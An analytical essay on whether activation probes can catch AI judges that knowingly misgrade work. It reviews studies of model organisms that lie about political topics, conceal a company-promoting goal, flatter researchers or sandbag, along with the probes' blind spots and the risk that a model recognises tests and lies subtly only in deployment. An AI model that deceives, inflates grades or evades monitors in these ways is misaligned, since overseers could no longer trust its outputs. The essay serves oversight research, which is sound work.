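The axial probe had a clearer advantage when the threshold was fixed in advance. In one test, models changed their answer to a multiple-choice question after seeing a hint. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and filled in "yes" as its reply. On all but the two smallest models, the axial probe caught 53–97% of these false replies with a false-positive rate of at most 7%. With the reasoning removed, the linear probes caught at most 42%.

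Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more complex probes, but they trained on only 1,000 examples, and larger probes may need far more. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes for detecting sabotage by AI agents kept improving as they added training data, up to the full training set.

### Political falsehoods that no researcher planted

Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to testing natural lies, using open-weight models that lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure without having been fine-tuned to lie. They put 90 questions to five sizes of Qwen3.5 and to Kimi K3, all from Chinese developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each answer and rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer contained a falsehood. Answers rated above 90 counted as deceptive and those below 10 as honest.

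Every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all models except the smallest Qwen model, even though the training data was almost entirely artificial examples. With a threshold set in advance on other data, the axial probe caught 86–100% of the deceptive answers from these models and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. The linear probes were less reliable at a fixed threshold. On Kimi K3, they caught only 17% of the deceptive answers, although they gave nearly all of them higher scores than the honest ones.

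These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. The researchers left out the 81% to 92% of each model's answers that fell between the two cutoffs, which are the evasive and partly true answers that would be hardest to classify. Each model's honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe could have done well partly by detecting the topic.

Haiku's labels also show only whether an answer is false, not whether the model believed it was false. A model that had come to believe a false official account of an event during training would be repeating it sincerely. These models sometimes answer truthfully, which suggests that they know at least some of the facts, but the study didn't check this for each question.

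### What a probe can detect instead of a lie

A detector can separate the lies from the honest answers in a test by using some other difference between them, such as which model wrote them. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested lie detectors on models that deliberately underperform. The detector caught 89% of the deceptive answers when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. It could also separate two honest models from each other, so it had evidently learned to recognize which model wrote an answer. The detector used numerical summaries of the text, not activations, but a probe could fail in the same way.

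This matters for the 99.5% result because the lies and the honest denials in that comparison came from two different organisms. Another test of the Bird Labs organism rules out this explanation more convincingly because it compares the same model's answers to the same question. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this organism to promote the company only if the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For free users, it behaves like the original model. The axial probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials of the goal to enterprise users, but only 2% when it gave the same denial to free users.

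The probe flagged only about 2% of the organism's honest denials of other goals to enterprise users, so it wasn't simply detecting the word "enterprise" either. It might still be detecting questions about the organism's active goal rather than false answers. The organism also learned to admit the goal if the user gives a password, so a researcher could test this by checking whether the probe flags those admissions.

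Lin and colleagues found a related problem in a language model they used as a monitor. It tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious than correct ones (a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion). A detector with this tendency would flag a judge's sincere mistakes along with its lies.

The wording of the instructions used in training also strongly affects what a probe detects. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, the facts that followed, the layer and the tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%.

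Researchers wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and giving in to pressure. Over ten test datasets, a probe with Apollo's original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the single best probe on a few held-out examples raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. On questions about known facts in which the model was under pressure to lie, the probe with the original instructions scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while the probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

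The 0.797 is an upper limit, because an auditor would have to choose a probe without seeing the results. When Natarajan and colleagues generated new examples of each type of deception, the matching probe was among the best three of the 16 in only half of the cases. Still, an auditor who wants to catch a judge inflating grades should probably train the probe on instructions about inflating grades rather than on a general instruction to be dishonest.

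The original probe also flagged harmless fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, but truthfully confirmed something damaging. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive, possibly because the answer conflicted with the role. A judge told to be encouraging could trigger the same false alarm by giving an honest low grade.

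False alarms can also come from habits that have nothing to do with lying. In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (December 2025), one team built models trained to underperform on tests, along with innocent decoys, and another team tried to tell them apart. Probes helped at first. The first team then added harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, which set off false alarms and made the other team less confident in the probes. Real judges also have many quirks, and fine-tuning a judge for grading may add more.

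### The missing test on a judge's grades

None of these studies tested a detector on a judge lying about a grade. The closest case is the organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, because it gives some users better feedback than it gives others. But both studies tested only whether detectors could catch it denying this habit. When Hollinsworth and colleagues placed an example of its flattery earlier in the conversation, the axial probe's AUROC for the later denial rose from 0.91 to 0.99. They didn't measure whether the probe would have flagged the flattering feedback itself.

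A detector that catches the organism denying that it flatters researchers may still miss the flattery in its feedback. The organism could know that it flatters researchers without having worked out what an honest assessment of a particular essay would be. A numerical score also gives a detector less input than a written denial, so it may be necessary to ask the organism afterward whether the score was truthful.

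The weights of this organism are public, so outside researchers could run the missing test. They could ask it to score the same flawed essays from 1 to 5, once for an apparent Anthropic researcher and once for someone else. Some essays should get a 5 only when the apparent researcher asks, and others should get a 5 both times because the organism misses the flaw. If the probe detects lying, then among the scores given to the apparent researcher it should flag the inflated 5s but not the sincere mistakes. A probe that detected only the model, the prompt or a wrong grade would fail, because both groups would contain flawed essays given a 5 by the same model for the same kind of user.

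## What a positive result and a clean result would each show

An auditor who runs an honesty probe on a judge's grades will get either some alarms or a *clean result*, in which the probe detects no sign of knowing misgrading. The value of an alarm depends heavily on how rare knowing misgrades are, while the value of a clean result depends more on whether the probe could have detected this judge's lies at all. The calculations here are illustrative, because nobody knows how often judges knowingly misgrade.

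### How many alarms are right

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 grades, 100 of them knowingly wrong, and the probe catches 73% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The Apollo probe did roughly this well on role-played lies after Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold, so these rates are probably optimistic for a judge.

The probe raises 73 true alarms. It also raises 99 false ones, which is 1% of the other 9,900 grades. So 73 of the 172 alarms are right, or 42%. In general, if p is the share of grades that are knowingly wrong, s is the share of those that the probe catches and f is its false-positive rate:

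share of alarms that are right = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on p, the share of grades that are knowingly wrong. It is about 7% if p is 0.1% and 89% if p is 10%.

The total number of alarms can be stronger evidence than any one of them. If the probe's false-positive rate for this judge is 1%, an honest judge would set off about 100 alarms in 10,000 grades. Chance would rarely move that by more than 20 or 30, so 172 alarms would be very suspicious. But if the rate were 1.7%, about 170 alarms would be normal. Probe thresholds have often shifted between settings, so the auditor should measure the false-positive rate on the same judge and the same kind of work. The grades used to measure it should include sincere mistakes, since a probe that responds to wrong answers in general would raise more false alarms on those.

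### From an alarm to a finding

An alarm needs support from evidence that doesn't share the probe's errors. Running the same probe on a reworded prompt would mostly repeat those errors. Suppose an independent check confirms 80% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. That leaves about 58 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 85% of the confirmed alarms are correct.

OpenAI already follows up probe alarms in stages. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes check every token the model generates. A judge's grades could go through similar stages, but regrading the work would show only that a grade was wrong, not that the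 judge knew it was wrong.

To show that the judge knew the grade was wrong, the auditor should first check the probabilities it gave each score, in case the pipeline sampled an unlikely one. The auditor should then confirm that the judge grades the same work correctly when nothing depends on the result, and that the wrong grade appears only when the judge has a stake in it.

Smith and colleagues explain why varying the stake is useful. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often infer the third. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and so can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. A judge might give a 5 because it wants to be accurate and believes the code works, or because it wants the code merged and believes the code is broken. Changing the stake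 while keeping the code the same helps separate these explanations.

Smith and colleagues also note that the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone has said. A judge that only outputs scores has no opportunity to act, but an auditor could give it one. For example, after the judge has given the maximum function a 5, the auditor could ask it to write a program that needs such a function. If the judge writes its own version that handles negative numbers instead of reusing the one it praised, that suggests it knew about the bug. The judge might have noticed the bug only during the second task, so the auditor should repeat the test on several functions.

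Another option is to write the first few words of the judge's answer and let it continue. Cooney and colleagues warn that this can change the belief the researcher is trying to measure. An opening such as "The answer is" probably does little harm, but "The bug in this function is" implies that there is a bug.

Descriptions of the judge's activations could suggest what to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods. If the description for a flagged grade mentioned negative numbers and a risk of the code being rejected, the auditor could remove each in turn and see whether the grade changed.

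Together, these checks could justify the claim that the judge reported a particular grade while representing it as wrong. A claim about the judge's general behavior would need more evidence. Cooney and colleagues point out that one harmful action can be hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence of a goal gives a stronger reason to expect more harm. Several confirmed misgrades that all favored the same developer would therefore be more worrying than the same number with no common beneficiary.

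### What a clean result takes for granted

The step from "the probe raised no alarm" to "the judge doesn't misgrade knowingly" relies on five premises:

1. A judge that misgrades knowingly has activations that represent the right grade, or its own dishonesty, when it reports the score.
2. The probe reads that representation.
3. It does so on this judge and these grading tasks.
4. The test included occasions on which the judge would misgrade.
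5. Training has not made the signal unreadable.

A judge might know that a grade is wrong without having an internal pattern for that knowledge that a probe could read. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model if doing so helps predict its behavior, which doesn't require such a pattern. They compare this to a chess program that chooses moves by searching ahead. The program might often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents a discovered attack. Similarly, a judge's dishonesty might be a regularity in its behavior without a common internal cause.

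Smith and colleagues don't think that language models are likely to work in exactly this way. Some evidence also suggests that deliberate reasoning is easier to find than this objection implies. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarizes research arguing that a small set of representations, which a model can put into words, carries its deliberate and flexible reasoning, while automatic processing happens outside this set. The research suggests that strategic deliberation and hidden objectives appear in the set before they reach the output. If this is right, a judge's plan to inflate a grade should be readable in these representations. Grade inflation that a judge has learned to do automatically might not be, although it is less clear that such a judge misgrades knowingly.

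A probe may respond to something that usually accompanies lying rather than to lying itself. Smith and colleagues compare this to interrogation, which works partly because people tend to be more stressed when they lie, so a calm liar can pass. The best way to check for this is to test the probe on cases where little changes except whether the statement is a lie, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did when their model organism gave the same denial to enterprise users and free users. A probe could also work without finding a special "deception" signal. Smith and colleagues suggest that a feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, regardless of who made them, would be a useful input for a lie detector.

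A probe may not work on the judge being audited, because lie detectors have often done much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. To check, an auditor can train a copy of the judge to misgrade some work that the original grades correctly, then see whether the probe catches it. This is much better evidence than results from another model, but lies trained into a copy may not resemble lies the judge learned by itself. Cooney and colleagues expect that their own model organisms still resemble prompted models in some ways. Genuine lying could come from any stage of training and might look different in the activations.

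The test lies are also likely to be easier to detect than average, because the auditor can use only lies that another method has exposed. Cooney and colleagues suggest that beliefs that one method can detect may be easier for other methods to detect. If so, the probe's measured sensitivity will be higher than its true sensitivity to lies that leave no other evidence.

**Whether the judge had reason to lie.** A judge that inflates grades only for one developer's models will look honest on everyone else's. Representative sampling helps, but it can't rule out rare misgrades. If a share p of grades are knowingly wrong and the probe catches a share s of them, the chance of no true alarm in n grades is (1 − ps)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit:

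p ≈ 3 / (ns)

With 1,000 grades and a probe that catches 60% of knowing misgrades, the limit is 0.5%, so a judge within the limit could still knowingly misgrade 5,000 answers out of a million.

The judge might also recognize the test. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written various prompts. It often guessed AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers for prompts from an honesty benchmark, but rarely for prompts from real applications. A judge that recognized a test might grade honestly until it was over. Cooney and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a model could lie in easily detectable ways during an evaluation and save subtler lies for deployment, which would make the detector look better than it is. They say nobody has studied this directly.

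The best response is to run the probe on the judge's ordinary work as well as on constructed tests. This needs no special prompt, and the auditor can ask any follow-up question in a separate copy of the conversation so that it doesn't affect the grade. The judge then has no test to recognize and faces its real incentives.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Training may change the signal a probe detects, so a probe that worked on one version of a judge needs to be validated again on the next.

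### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

Auditors will rarely be certain of all five premises, but a clean result can still be evidence. How much it should change their minds depends on the *prior*, the probability they gave to knowing misgrading before the test. Let π be the prior, s the chance of an alarm if the judge misgrades knowingly and f the chance of an alarm if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a test with no alarm:

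π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior probability that the judge knowingly reports wrong grades is 10%. After a clean result from a probe with 60% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, that probability falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.63), or 6%. With 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, it falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.891), or 0.6%. So a clean result from the weaker probe should barely reassure the auditor, while one from the stronger probe reduces the probability by a factor of almost 20.

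Testing more grades doesn't reliably make up for a weak probe. A probe that can't detect this judge's kind of lie on one essay probably can't detect it on the next, so the readings probably aren't independent. If they were, ten silent readings from the weaker probe would bring the probability down to 0.04%.

To include this possibility, let b be the chance that the probe is blind to this judge's kind of lie, meaning that it responds to the lies exactly as it would to honest grades. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the judge misgrades knowingly divided by the probability that it doesn't:

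- If the probe works, each silent reading multiplies the odds by r = (1 − s) / (1 − f), which is less than 1 for any useful probe. After n readings, the factor is rⁿ.
- If the probe is blind, silence is equally likely from an honest judge and a dishonest one. The factor is 1, however many readings there are.
- Averaging over these two possibilities gives a factor of b + (1 − b)rⁿ.

Converting the odds back to a probability gives:

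π[b + (1 − b)rⁿ] / {π[b + (1 − b)rⁿ] + 1 − π}

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks toward zero, and the probability approaches πb / (πb + 1 − π). With a 10% prior and a 50% chance of blindness, this limit is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The table shows how quickly the probability approaches the limit with the weaker probe, assuming that a dishonest judge would lie on every item tested.

| Readings without an alarm | Probe known to work | 50% chance that the probe is blind |
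|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | 5.3% |

(With 30% false positives, even an honest judge would rarely get through ten readings without an alarm. In practice, an auditor would check whether the number of alarms was about what an honest judge would produce. The limit is the same, because a blind probe would produce that number too.)

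The limit doesn't depend on s or f, so a more sensitive probe reaches it sooner but can't get below it. Only a lower prior or a lower chance of blindness reduces the limit. For a model that has inflated grades for its peers in experiments, an auditor might start from a prior of 50%, which raises the limit to 33%. If the prior stays at 10%, the limit is below 1% only when the chance of blindness is under about 9%.

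Testing the probe on lies by copies of the judge can reduce that chance. Adding another detector also helps, but only if it has different blind spots. If two detectors each have an independent 50% chance of being blind, the chance that both are blind is 25%, and the limit falls to 2.7%. Two probes trained on the same lies would probably share most of their blind spots. Combining a probe with a behavioral test, such as changing the stake, should work better because the two would usually fail for different reasons.

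### An honest judge can still grade badly

A clean result, even if completely reliable, would rule out only wrong grades that the judge knows are wrong. Suppose 1,500 of a judge's 10,000 grades are wrong, and the judge knows this about 100 of them. A perfect honesty probe would find those 100 but miss the other 1,400, which the judge believes are correct.

Some of these could be systematic. If a developer trained the judge on ratings from people who preferred confident writing, the judge might sincerely treat confidence as a sign of quality. It would then favor any model that writes confidently, and an honesty probe would be right not to flag it. Cooney and colleagues think training could probably also give even an honest model a harmful goal that it isn't aware of enough to report. A judge with such a goal might favor its developer's products without representing any of its grades as wrong.

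These problems are often easier to find than lies. Smith and colleagues give the example of chatbots that flatter their users. Developers can measure flattery from a chatbot's behavior and adjust its training without deciding what it believes. Similarly, an auditor can measure a judge's accuracy on work with known grades and check whether changing the style or author of an answer changes its score. A judge that misgrades knowingly might behave well during such tests, which is the main reason to look for evidence in its activations too.

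### What auditors can do with probes now

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that they will be useful as one auditing tool among several. This requires only a moderate signal, and the detector may even be picking up something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehavior. The *strong hope* is that detectors will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is honest. Their example is being able to say, with at least 95% probability, that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

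For a judge, the weak hope would justify using a probe to decide which grades people should check. In the example with 10,000 grades, a reviewer who checks only the 172 flagged grades will see 73 of the 100 knowing misgrades. A random sample of 172 grades would include fewer than two on average. The reviewer therefore sees about 42 times as many knowing misgrades with the probe, even though most of its alarms are false. A developer could also reasonably keep flagged grades out of its training data until someone has checked them, since discarding a few honest grades does little harm.

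Companies already use probes in a similar way to detect misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe screens conversations and passes suspicious ones to a language model. Neither system is designed to detect misaligned models. Detecting misuse may also be easier, because a dangerous request is usually visible in the text, while a knowingly wrong grade can look exactly like an honest mistake.

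If the strong hope held, a clean result could be enough to trust a judge not to misgrade knowingly, without anyone checking its grades for this, and a positive result could be enough to withdraw the judge. Cooney and colleagues think this is worth aiming for because the most dangerous misaligned models may need to be aware of their goals across many contexts to carry out a coherent plan. For instance, a judge that skewed a long competition between models might have to pursue the same aim over thousands of separate calls, and evidence about its beliefs could reveal more than a sample of its grades.

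They conclude that current methods fall far short of the strong hope but could plausibly fulfill the weak one. Hollinsworth and colleagues' later probes are better but still missed most of a typical model organism's lies at a low false-positive rate. The probes may also share a blind spot. Suppose the prior probability that a judge knowingly reports wrong grades is 10%, and there is a 50% chance that every probe would miss it. Clean readings could then never lower the probability below 5.3%, so no number of them could support a claim of 95% confidence that the judge is honest.

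Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully and toward safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes investigating incidents in which Claude misbehaved, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey considers it urgent to improve and evaluate methods of monitoring activations as well as deploy them, which fits the weak hope better than the strong one.

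Lindsey also explains why the need for such tools is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence that judges have knowingly misgraded work comes from their written reasoning. If newer judges can work out which false grade to give without writing out that reasoning, auditors will have to depend more on activations, whether or not the tools for reading them are reliable.
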